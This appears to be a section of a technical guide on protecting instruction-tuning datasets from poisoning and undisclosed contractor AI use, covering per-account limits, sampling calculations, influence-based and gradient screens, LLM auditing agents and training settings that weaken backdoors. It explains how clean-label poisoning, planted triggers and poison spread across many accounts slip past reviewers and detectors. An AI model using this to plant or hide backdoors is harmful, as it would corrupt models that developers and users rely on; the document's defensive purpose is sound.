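To place 100 poisoned examples, an attacker needs one account in every 300, whatever the limit on examples per account. A lower limit therefore helps only if extra accounts are hard to get or if poisoners act separately. Suppose one contractor in 1,000 is a poisoner working alone. A team of 300 contractors has a 26% chance of including at least one, and a team of 1,500 has a 78% chance. But each poisoner in the larger team can place only 20 examples, and poisoners with different aims don't combine into one attack. Twenty examples may still be enough to poison some models, since ten were enough in some experiments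 on models tuned with LoRA.

Limiting each contractor to 20 examples is expensive. If signing up, training and testing a contractor takes two paid hours at $40 an hour, the extra 1,200 people cost $96,000. A poisoner would pay $280 for four extra accounts at the $70 price advertised to AlgorithmWatch's reporters, assuming the seller delivered them. Data quality may also fall, because contractors who stop after 20 examples get little practice.

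A cheaper option is to keep the overall limit at 100 and set a lower one for sensitive tasks, such as open-ended writing. Both limits should apply to everything a person has written, edited or approved across all deliveries. Otherwise someone could stay within the limit on each delivery and still supply hundreds of examples in total.

### Contractors who use AI without saying so

Undisclosed AI use is much better documented than poisoning. It makes the provenance record false, because the entry for tools will read "none" even though an unknown model wrote the answer. If a tenth of the contractors' work came from chatbots, the dataset would contain 3,000 examples from teacher models that the team hadn't chosen and couldn't identify.

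Researchers who pay people online for written answers have the same problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen AI-generated responses. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such responses. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The survey may have attracted people already worried about the problem, and only 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourcing to train models.

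The 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions and speed:

| Sign of AI use | Researchers who reported it (of 44) | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 28 | The worker writes formally or learned the language at school |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 | The worker is skilled, or drafted the text elsewhere |
| Overly fluent or generic text | 19 | The worker is a professional writer |
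| Close similarity between different workers | 14 | The task allows few different answers |
| Formatting marks in the text | 14 | The worker's text editor added them |
| Resemblance to known AI output | 13 | The subject has standard phrases |
| The worker's own admission | 9 | None |
| Automated detection software | 5 | The software made a mistake |

Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected AI use and 31 had tried to prevent it. Twenty-one had warned workers against it, and 19 had used attention checks, simple questions that show whether someone is reading. Ten had disabled copying and pasting, and six had added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. Five of the ten who took no precautions didn't know what to do. These figures can't show how well the measures work, because researchers whose precautions had fully worked wouldn't be among the 44. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend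 making AI harder to use where human answers are essential, but warn that people can get around every technical obstacle and that automated agents can now complete whole surveys alone.

After finding AI-generated text, 25 of the researchers excluded it, 12 kept it with a label, 11 set it aside for separate analysis and six included it like any other data. Some did more than one of these. Seventeen rejected the workers' submissions and 17 blocked the workers, while 13 took no action against anyone. For training data, it is sensible to remove suspected examples but store them separately, since they may help to identify similar ones.

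Older estimates instead measured the share of workers who used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 study that put it at 30% to 40% for text production, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Neither figure is a good estimate for a professional data vendor in late 2026, because the pay, rules and available models are different.

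### Reviewers on OpenAI projects

Cox obtained some of the guidance for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI. One document forbids them to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable." Reviewers look instead for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work, and the document advises them to judge the overall pattern. They may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

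A detector can be unfair to honest contractors even when it is mostly accurate. Suppose it catches 80% of AI-written examples and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 3,000 of the contractors' 30,000 examples are AI-written, it flags 2,400 of those and 1,350 written by people, so more than a third of the flagged examples are human-written. Someone who wrote 100 examples honestly would have about five flagged, and would almost certainly have at least one.

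Looking at all of a contractor's work helps, because an honest writer would average five flags per 100 pieces and someone who always used AI would average 80. But false flags are probably not spread evenly among honest writers. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may collect far more than five, so a high count still needs a human decision.

The guidance also tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, since the person could then hide the signs more easily. But an honest contractor who loses work can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A vendor could ask the contractor to explain in a short call how they wrote a few of the examples, without revealing which signs caused the suspicion.

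Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which told him that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor described AI use as "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP." Strict enforcement makes people less willing to admit using AI. A rule that allows uses such as grammar correction if the contractor declares them would produce more accurate records, though some contractors would declare less than they had used. In the survey, 61 of 120 researchers described cases in which limited AI use could be acceptable, most often for polishing language.

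### Scoring reviewers without known answers

AI use can also make agreement scores useless. If two reviewers paste every example into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, they agree almost perfectly and look more reliable than two careful reviewers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. It is based on peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's, without needing the correct answers. Their version gives credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers can't explain.

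The team first has a popular model judge the same examples, and groups the examples by the model's verdict. Within each group, it measures how often a reviewer matches a randomly chosen colleague on the same example. It then subtracts how often the reviewer's verdict on one example matches the colleague's verdict on a different example. For simple accept-or-reject judgements, the score is

S = P(match on the same example) − P(match on two different examples)

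with both probabilities calculated within a group, and the group scores averaged according to how common each verdict is. The second term removes the agreement that arises merely because both people accept most things.

Suppose the model accepts 1,000 examples, 200 of which have a fault it missed, and careful reviewers judge 90% of examples correctly. Two careful reviewers give the same verdict on the same example 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Each accepts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the 1,000 examples, so their verdicts on two different examples match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. Their score is the difference, about 0.205. A reviewer who copies the model accepts every example, so they match a careful reviewer 74% of the time whether the two are compared on the same example or on different ones, and they score zero. Two copiers always match in both comparisons, so they also score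 zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five language models. After they accounted for a model's answers, the human labels were more strongly related to each other than the machine labels were, provided the cheaters had used that same model. Separate sets of machine answers usually remained somewhat related, so cheaters won't always score exactly zero. In tests with simulated cheaters, the method was more robust than the alternatives when the crowd mixed different kinds of worker.

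The main guarantee covers people who do some tasks honestly and copy or guess the rest. The researchers say that catching every form of cheating might require checking many answers against the truth. They regard more complicated strategies as impractical for lazy workers and closer to malicious behaviour, but a team worried about poisoning has to expect malicious behaviour. A reviewer who judges nearly everything carefully but approves a few poisoned examples would get almost the full score. The method also suits multiple-choice judgements better than written answers, so in instruction tuning it is more useful for checking reviewers than for checking writers.

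### Buying through a vendor

A developer that buys examples from a vendor doesn't run most of these checks itself. The vendor should deliver each example with a contributor number that stays the same across deliveries, along with the results of its checks and the names of any subcontractors. A contract can require this, but the developer still has to verify it, for instance by mixing its own known-answer questions into the work. The developer also depends on the security of the vendor's computers.

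Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected when attackers released a password-stealing version of LiteLLM in March 2026. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have obtained Mercor's data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the gang claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Samples the gang published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor hired outside investigators and did not answer questions about the gang's claims.

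Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, which also led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Benzinga reported that OpenAI continued its Mercor projects while checking whether the breach had exposed its own datasets, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said the breach had not affected users' data.

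The April coverage describes theft and exposure but mentions no alteration of training data. Copying a file doesn't make the examples in it any less trustworthy. But passwords that let someone read a file may also let them change it, so a customer shouldn't assume that the intruder only made copies. For deliveries it received before the breach, a customer can use its own stored files and their hashes. For work delivered during or after the breach, it needs something the intruder couldn't have changed, such as hashes that the contractors' writing software recorded elsewhere when they submitted their examples. Without such hashes, the vendor would have to send examples back to their authors to confirm the text, and checking only a random sample could easily miss a small alteration.

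Theft can also make later tampering easier. Halborn, a security company, warns that attackers who know how OpenAI collects its training data might poison it more effectively. Stolen review guides and known-answer questions would be especially useful to them, so after a breach a vendor should replace its known-answer questions as well as its passwords.

### How closely to watch workers

Rented accounts and pasted chatbot answers are the best reasons for closer monitoring. A vendor that checks identity only once can't tell when someone else takes over an account, a problem that repeated face checks address. Records of typing address the problem of pasted answers, since a vendor can't tell from the finished text alone whether someone typed it.

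Workers have also complained to European regulators about these practices, among others. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, each on behalf of an individual Outlier worker. Two went to Austria and one each to France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group argues in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that the company collects huge amounts of personal data and forces workers through invasive biometric checks before they can earn money. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers.

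According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, found that these records could be turned into a video replaying an entire work session. Workers also have to send identity documents and videos of their faces to the company Persona, which, according to the complaints, repeats the checks without explanation.

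Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, also reports allegations that some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and that Scale AI ignored workers' requests to see their own data. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and says it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo's article appeared on 28 October.

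The practices in the complaints differ in how much they protect data integrity. Advertising trackers don't show who wrote an example. Face checks can reveal a rented account, and typing records can reveal pasted text, but neither would stop a poisoner who uses their own account and types their own examples. Monitoring is therefore much easier to justify as a way to combat fraud and AI use than as a way to combat poisoning.

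A team can get most of the benefit from much less data. It could track activity only on the page where people do the work, recording the time spent on each task and the length of any pasted passage, and delete the records once reviewers have accepted the examples. It could limit further face checks to accounts with a specific sign of sharing, such as logins from two countries within an hour. Workers should know about all of this in advance. Keeping less data also benefits the vendor, because an intruder can't steal face videos the vendor has deleted.

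### Whether pay and time pressure affect quality

Low pay and short deadlines are plausible causes of bad data, but there is little direct evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and reports that workers are paid less for overtime. Lower overtime pay gives them a reason to hurry, but the report doesn't show how many more mistakes they make. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 127 researchers commented on the effects of AI use, and only two of them mentioned that it was less common when the pay was fair, the tasks were meaningful or there was enough time. The survey's conclusions leave the influence of working conditions open.

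Higher pay could either encourage or discourage cheating. Suppose a task pays $20 and takes an hour to do honestly, or ten minutes with a chatbot. Cheating raises the worker's earnings from $20 to $120 an hour. If the vendor doubles the pay, honest work brings in $40 an hour and cheating $240, so the worker gains twice as much by cheating but also has a better job to lose. The effect will depend on how likely workers think they are to be caught. High pay also makes accounts more valuable to rent, as the trade in European and North American accounts shows. Paying by the hour removes the reward for speed, but the vendor then has to verify the hours worked, which may lead to more monitoring.

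A developer could test on its own data how the method of payment affects quality. It could pay a random half of its contractors by the hour and the other half by the task, give both groups similar requests, and have reviewers count the errors and suspected AI answers without knowing which group wrote them. With 15,000 examples per group, even fairly small differences should be visible, and the result would be more useful to that developer than a general survey.

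Contractors also do bad work for reasons other than money. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox that the work brought "no joy" and no sense of contributing to society. Another, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing the worst responses on purpose to sabotage the models. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. But in instruction tuning, often only one person writes the answer to a request, so there may be no honest answers to outweigh a bad one.

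## Inspecting a dataset before training

Once the team has admitted data from every source, it can audit all 100,000 examples together and find problems that nobody could see in a single delivery, such as the same odd recommendation in the work of several contractors. Starting with the checks that take the least effort, the team confirms that the records are complete, removes duplicates and test questions, reads a sample, runs automated screens, traces whatever they flag to its source, and writes down its decision. The order matters because the early steps remove material that would hinder the later ones. For example, 500 copies of one harmless joke, if left in, would waste reviewers' time and might look like a coordinated attack.

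### Records, duplicates and test questions

A script can audit the records without anyone reading the examples. It checks that every example has a complete provenance record and that its text matches the last hash in its edit history. It also compares totals. If the contractors' file holds 30,140 examples but the vendor delivered 30,000, someone has to explain the extra 140. Examples with gaps in their records go back into quarantine.

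Exact duplicates are easy to find by removing differences in spacing and capitals and then hashing the text. For near-duplicates, a common method is to break each text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculate

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of sequences in the two texts. If each text has 40 sequences and they share 36, J is 36/44, or 0.82. A team might treat anything above 0.8 as a duplicate and keep one copy. It should also note who supplied the others, because an account that submitted 300 copies of one answer deserves a closer look. Removing duplicates limits how often the model sees a given text, but it doesn't stop a poisoner who writes 100 different examples.

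Overlap with test sets can make a model look better than it is, because the model may have memorised the answers. A script can search for long runs of words, perhaps 13 in a row, that also occur in a test question. A person should check the matches, since stock instructions such as "choose the best answer from the options below" are common. The search misses translated or reworded questions. Lineage links can find some of these, as they did with the Omni-MATH questions in Caco-1.3M.

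### How many examples to read

Suppose the dataset contains K poisoned examples and reviewers read a random share f of it. When they read a poisoned example, they recognise it with probability r. The chance that they read and recognise any particular one is fr, so the chance that they miss it is 1 − fr. If the examples are independent, the chance of missing all K is (1 − fr)^K. The chance of spotting at least one is therefore

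P ≈ 1 − (1 − fr)^K

This is an approximation because reviewers read a fixed number of examples without repeats, but the difference is negligible in a dataset this large.

The table applies the formula to the 100,000-example dataset, allowing one minute per example.

| Examples read | Hours | 100 poisoned, r = 1 | 100 poisoned, r = 0.2 | 10 poisoned, r = 1 | 10 poisoned, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
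| 1,000 | 17 | 63% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 95% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 15,000 | 250 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 80% | 26% |

With perfect recognition, a week or so of reading is enough to make finding at least one of 100 poisoned examples very likely. If reviewers recognise only one in five, the same week gives slightly worse than even odds. The share that the team has to read for a chosen P is

f = [1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)] / r

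so halving r doubles the reading. Since f is a share, a bigger dataset also means more work. If the dataset grew to a million examples and still held 100 poisoned ones, a 95% chance would take about 30,000 readings even with perfect recognition.

### Why reviewers miss poisoned examples

Clean-label examples make r small because each one looks acceptable when read alone. Wan and colleagues expected human reviewers to miss theirs but didn't test this.

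In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), seven paid students, all native English speakers, tried to pick out poisoned film reviews from pages that mixed ten poisoned texts with ten clean ones. They missed 22% of the most conspicuous kind. With five subtler kinds, whose labels were nearly always correct, they missed between 45% and 76%, which puts r between 0.24 and 0.55.

Those conditions were generous, because the students had practised on poisoned texts and knew that some of the texts they were given were poisoned. Someone auditing the 100,000-example dataset might read a thousand clean examples for each poisoned one, without knowing whether there were any. Therefore 0.2 is a reasonable assumption, and perhaps an optimistic one, although film reviews differ from answers to requests.

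Sun and colleagues argue that planted names and places blend into creative writing but would stand out in multiple-choice questions or mathematics. This is another reason to draw more of the sample from open-ended tasks.

A team can estimate its own r by mixing harmless decoys into the reviewers' batches. If it adds 40 answers that all mention the same invented brand of teapot, and reviewers flag eight, r is about 0.2 for that kind of content. The decoys must stay out of the real dataset, and the team can use the hashes to check this. In *Evian*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to test an automated audit of datasets that combine images and text. They planted subtle defects to build a test set of 300,000 samples, and their software then checked each answer's description of the image, its reasoning and its factual claims separately. Separate checks should help with factual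 errors and bad logic, but a clean-label example may contain neither.

### When to sample by contributor

The formula is too simple because it treats each recognition of a poisoned example as a separate event, while reviewers notice a pattern more easily when they read one contractor's examples one after another. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about three of the 100 poisoned examples.

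Suppose the team instead reads ten examples from each of the 300 contractors, which is also 3,000 readings. If one contractor wrote all 100 poisoned examples, the reviewer sees ten of them in a row. Even if r stays at 0.2, the chance of recognising at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%, compared with 45% for the random sample. Most of that gain comes from reading only contractors' work, since a random sample of 3,000 from their 30,000 examples would give 87%. Seeing the examples side by side should also raise r, an effect these percentages don't include.

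Sampling by contributor works best when a few accounts supplied most of the poisoned examples. If an attacker spreads 100 examples over 100 accounts, no single account's batch shows a pattern. Reading only contractors' work also misses any poisoned examples that came from a public repository. A sensible plan is to read some examples from every source, grouped by contributor, originating dataset or generating model, and to use a smaller random sample of the whole dataset to estimate how common ordinary errors are.

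### High-loss filtering

Software can score every example in a dataset too large for people to read in full. High-loss filtering, one of the oldest methods for instruction data, relies on wrong answers being hard for a partly trained model to predict.

Wan and colleagues tried this in 2023 on about 5,000 examples, 100 of which were dirty-label poisoned examples about James Bond. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes through the data and then ranked the examples. To remove half of the poisoned ones, they had to discard 6.3% of the dataset, or about 315 examples, roughly five-sixths of which were harmless. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of the texts that mentioned Bond, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3.0%.

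The result depended heavily on which checkpoint (saved version of the model) was used to compute the losses. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, removing half of the poisoned examples meant discarding 22.4% of the dataset, because nearly every example had a high loss. With a model trained for six passes, it meant discarding 53.2%, slightly worse than discarding examples at random, because the model had by then learned the poisoned examples too. A team can't easily choose the right checkpoint in advance, since it would need to know which examples were poisoned.

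Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, got a worse result with a much smaller model. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so a random selection of 1,000 would have included about 20, but the 1,000 with the highest loss included none. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of the disagreement, but a filter this sensitive is hard to rely on.

High-loss filtering may also remove some of the most useful examples, because unusual material, such as difficult mathematics and rare languages, tends to have high loss. It is less likely to catch clean-label poisoned examples, because their correct answers are often easy to predict. It is better to use high loss to choose which examples people read than to delete examples automatically.

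### Influence-based detection

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a particular training example were absent. For a training example z and a test question q, removing z changes the loss on q by approximately

ΔL(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

N is the number of training examples. The gradients ∇L describe how each example's loss changes with the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means z helped the model answer q. Inverting H exactly is infeasible for a large model because the computation grows with the cube of the number of weights, so researchers use approximations.

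An auditor doesn't know which test questions contain the trigger, and many clean training examples also have a strong influence. Li therefore reverses the meaning of the test texts, for instance by adding "Not:" at the beginning, and calculates the influence again. If a clean example pushes the model towards "positive" for the original text, its influence should change sign for the reversed one. A poisoned example trains the model to react to a name, which remains in the reversed text, so the example's influence stays strong and keeps the same sign.

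With one such reversal, the method flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. That trial also used test texts chosen for containing many of the trigger words, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Li then combined six ways of altering the texts and tested two rules on 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned. A rule based on how much the influence varied caught all 33, with a precision of 66%. A rule that required agreement between different kinds of alteration caught 91% of them with no false alarms. Li reports an accuracy of 95.0% for the second rule, but those figures imply 99.7%, so that result needs repeating.

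The precision would be much lower in a dataset with a smaller share of poisoned examples. The first rule, which had a precision of 66%, flagged 17 of 967 clean examples (1.8%). At that rate, it would raise about 1,760 false alarms in the 100,000-example dataset alongside the 100 poisoned examples, so only about one in 19 flagged examples would be poisoned.

The method did worse outside sentiment classification. On school mathematics problems, six of the ten most suspicious examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining still eliminated the planted answer without reducing accuracy, so a filter may not have to find every poisoned example. Li didn't have enough memory to run the full method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and used a simpler version. It flagged every poisoned example, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were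 poisoned. Since 5% of the data was poisoned, it must have flagged about 85% of the dataset.

The calculations for 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one data-centre processor with one of the smallest T5 models. At that rate, the 100,000-example dataset would take up to 400 hours, and a model of ordinary size would take far longer.

Researchers also disagree about how well influence estimates work in general. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a standard keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks for tracing a model's facts to its training data and loses to them on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that real datasets don't come with a list of their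 bad examples, so researchers test these methods on problems they planted themselves. The resulting error rates may not hold for poisoned examples designed differently.

### Clustering and gradient screens

Clustering methods turn each example into a long list of numbers and look for a group that stands apart. The numbers may come from a model's internal representation of the text or from the example's gradient, which shows how training on it would change the model's weights. Poisoned examples that all teach the same unusual behaviour should end up close together.

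In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two clustering methods with a method of their own. They used Llama-2-7B, four kinds of trigger and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples, with 10% of the data poisoned. CUBE, which clusters internal representations, caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every test, but its scores imply that between 45% and 81% of the examples it flagged were clean. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, caught between 88.5% and 100% of the poisoned examples and flagged almost no clean ones.

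GraCeFul worked well on poisoned datasets, but on clean ones it discarded 20.6% of the data on average and nearly half of one dataset. CUBE discarded 26.6%. Clustering splits data into groups even when none of them is malicious. It also works poorly when poisoned examples are too rare to form a group, as they usually are in an audit. Comparing every pair in a dataset of 100,000 examples takes about five billion comparisons.

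GradSentry avoids clustering by scoring each example separately. It takes part of the gradient for the model's output layer and calculates its 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the example pushes the weights in different directions. The score is

S = −(1 / log 16) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

A score near 0 means nearly all the push is in one direction, and a score of 1 means it is spread evenly over all 16 directions. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ordinary example mostly reinforces what the model already does, and that a poisoned one spreads the push more widely because the model has to learn both a normal answer and a link between trigger and response. The software looks for a gap between low and high scores and removes every example above it.

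GradSentry caught every poisoned example in the main tests. On three datasets, at least 95% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but on WebQA, a collection of web questions, only 54% to 58% were. It kept 97.2% of the examples in clean datasets. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about half an hour to an hour and a half for all 100,000, which makes it by far the most practical of these methods. It also caught every poisoned example in an attack its designers built to evade it, though outsiders might build a stronger attack.

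However, every attack in the study added the same sort of suspicious link to the answer, and the method depends on the answer having changed. The results therefore don't show whether it can detect clean-label examples. The lowest poisoned share tested was 1%, ten times the share in the 100,000-example dataset with 100 poisoned examples.

### Review by language models

A language model can read every example, so f = 1. Even if it recognised only 5% of poisoned examples, it would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one out of 100. That example would still be hard to find among the false alarms.

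Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes, and then flag every example that matched one. It caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor attack with an odd trigger word. It also flagged 7.8% of a dataset that contained no poisoned examples, a rate that would produce 7,800 false alarms in the 100,000-example dataset. A screen is useful only if it flags poisoned examples at a higher rate than clean ones. If the model caught only five of 100 poisoned examples, people would do better to read 7,800 examples chosen at random, which would include about eight poisoned ones.

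Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a model to judge whole datasets instead of single examples. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, audited eight harmful tuning jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each, and gave a risk score from 0 to 10 in each audit. The harmful datasets consisted of examples that content filters pass. When the agent could only read the data, it detected the harmful jobs in 23.1% of audits at a false-positive rate of 1%, and in 43.1% at a rate of 5%. When it could also use the models from before and after tuning, and all its other tools, it detected them in 56.2% of audits at the 1% rate. The agent audited harmless jobs only 100 times in total, so a 1% rate means one false positive.

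The agent read the data one line at a time and chose how many lines to read, which is a poor way to find rare examples. With the data alone, it particularly struggled with a dataset in which 1% of the examples were harmful. For a version that could also question the models, adding summaries of the whole dataset, written chunk by chunk by other copies of a model, raised detection at the 1% rate from 20.3% to 43.7%. Newer models may well do better than Sonnet 4, but the team would still have to find the bad examples itself, because the agent gives a verdict only on the dataset as a whole.

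Some poisoning survived every data-level defence that Draganov and colleagues tested, so they recommend also auditing the trained model, including with methods that examine its internal workings.

### Tracing flagged examples to a source

If the false-alarm rates from these tests carried over to the 100,000-example dataset, people would have a lot to read even if nobody had poisoned it:

| Screen | Clean examples flagged | False alarms in 100,000 | Hours to read them |
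|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) | 2.8% | 2,830 | 47 |
| Language model (Draganov and colleagues) | 7.8% | 7,800 | 130 |
| GraCeFul (Zhao and colleagues) | 20.6% | 20,630 | 344 |
| CUBE (Zhao and colleagues) | 26.6% | 26,620 | 444 |

Counting the flags for each source is better than deleting everything flagged, which would be quicker but could remove a fifth of the team's data. If a screen flags 3% of clean examples and half of poisoned ones, an honest contractor with 100 examples would have about three flags, while one whose examples were all poisoned would have about 50. Even a contractor with 20 poisoned examples among the 100 would average 12. Only about one honest contractor in 1,000 would reach ten by chance, so reading the work of everyone with ten or more flags would take a few hours.

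As with AI detectors, false alarms may fall mostly on certain honest people, such as a contractor who writes about medieval law or in Portuguese, so the investigator should compare each person with others who did similar work. It is also useful to count suspicious examples by repository, generating model, editor, script and delivery date. If all of them passed through one conversion script, the contractors may have had nothing to do with the problem.

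One confirmed poisoned example can help an investigator find more. The investigator pulls everything from the same account, follows the lineage links to translations and edited copies, and searches the rest of the dataset for similar examples. *SAGE* (2026) tested this kind of similarity search on images. When the search had clean images from every category for comparison, two confirmed poisoned images were enough to find most of the others in three of the attacks. With a less balanced set of clean images, it took about five, and the search also removed some 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. For text, an investigator should likewise compare a suspicious poem, for example, with ordinary poems as well as with the whole dataset, though the numbers may be quite different.

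Weak evidence can be enough to justify removing all of contractor 112's work, which is only 0.1% of the dataset. Refusing to pay or dismissing the contractor should require much stronger evidence, because the contractor may just have a favourite shop.

### Writing down the decision

The audit report should let someone else repeat the audit. It identifies the dataset by version and root hash, lists each check with its software version and threshold, and describes how the team drew its sample. It also records who read the examples, how many decoys they recognised, what they flagged, what happened to each flagged group and who approved the result.

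Before the audit starts, the team should set a threshold for action, such as investigating any contractor with ten flags. A team that waits until just before a scheduled training run will be tempted to set the threshold high to avoid a delay. The team should also seal the dataset before choosing the random sample, so that nobody who can edit the files knows which examples the reviewers will read.

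After removing examples, the team should confirm that the new version differs from the audited one only by the listed removals, because the audit doesn't cover examples added later.

### What a clean audit entitles a team to say

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random examples and find nothing suspicious. The sampling formula then gives an upper limit on how many poisoned examples there could be. With 95% confidence, the limit is

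K = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − fr) ≈ 3 / (fr)

If reviewers recognise every poisoned example they read, this comes to about 100 poisoned examples in the 100,000-example dataset. If r is 0.2, it is about 500, five times the planning figure. The team can say: "We read 3,000 examples chosen at random and found no poisoned ones. If our reviewers recognise one in five, the dataset probably contains fewer than 500." It cannot claim that the dataset is free of poisoning, or even that an attack of 100 examples is unlikely.

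More reading lowers the limit only up to a point. If r is 0.2 and the dataset contains ten poisoned examples, reviewers who spent 1,667 hours reading all 100,000 examples would still have an 11% chance of missing all ten. The estimate of r is also uncertain, particularly if it comes from 40 decoys that all concern teapots, and the limit applies only to poisoned examples about as easy to recognise as the decoys. If the text shows no sign of the planted behaviour, as with the hidden preferences that some teacher models pass on, r is zero and the formula gives no limit.

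The automated screens support similarly narrow claims. A team that ran GradSentry and found nothing can say that it saw no sign of the kinds of attack that Zhao and colleagues tested the method against. After the mechanical checks, it can say with much more confidence that every example has a complete record, the texts match their hashes, and no test question appears word for word. The team still has to rely partly on trust that the contributors were honest, and it still has to test the model it trains.

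## Training choices, tests of the trained model and repair

A dataset that passes inspection may still contain poisoned examples, so the remaining safeguards apply to the training run and to the model it produces.

### Training settings that weaken poisoning

Wan and colleagues found that training less weakened the attack, because their model learned ordinary tasks sooner than it learned the planted association with James Bond. With two epochs (passes through the data) instead of ten, the model misclassified 21.4% of the texts that mentioned Bond, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary texts was 4.5% lower. With ten epochs and a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, it misclassified 29.9% of the Bond texts and its accuracy on ordinary texts was 8.0% lower. These tests used dirty-label examples and a model with 3 billion parameters. A team using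 this defense would lose accuracy on every run, including runs on clean data, and a team that already trains for one or two epochs has little more to gain.

A lower learning rate also raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, which is still below the planning figure of 100.

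Another choice concerns which tokens count towards the loss. The usual loss covers only the answer y. A training program can include the request x as well:

L = −Σ log p(xₛ | x₁, …, xₛ₋₁) − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Sun and colleagues tried both versions on three models with their ten poisoned examples. Including the request cut average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. They think the request tokens dilute the poisoned content, all of which is in the answers. The benefit varied widely between models. Attack success fell from 37.1% to 4.4% in Qwen-2-7B and from 45.3% to 22.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% in Gemma-2-9B. They give no figure for the effect on ordinary answers, so a team should measure that before switching.

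Training all the weights instead of using LoRA reduced attack success even more in their experiments, and scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed. However, the LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high. This may explain part of the difference, because the learning rate strongly affected the other attacks.

The order of the data also affects how well poisoning works. When Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama at the start of tuning, the backdoors had almost vanished after about 100,000 clean examples. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. A team could therefore train on its least trusted sources first and finish with the data it has checked most carefully. This defence is inferred from attack results and has not been tested, and it might also make the model forget useful skills from the early sources.

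Backdoors from pretraining faded more slowly. When the researchers gave a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining, attack success declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In a separate experiment with about 1,000 steps of clean training after the poisoning, the model soon stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger, but the real trigger lost its effect slowly. Some clean training may therefore make a backdoor harder to find by accident without removing it.

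### Why standard benchmarks miss narrow poisoning

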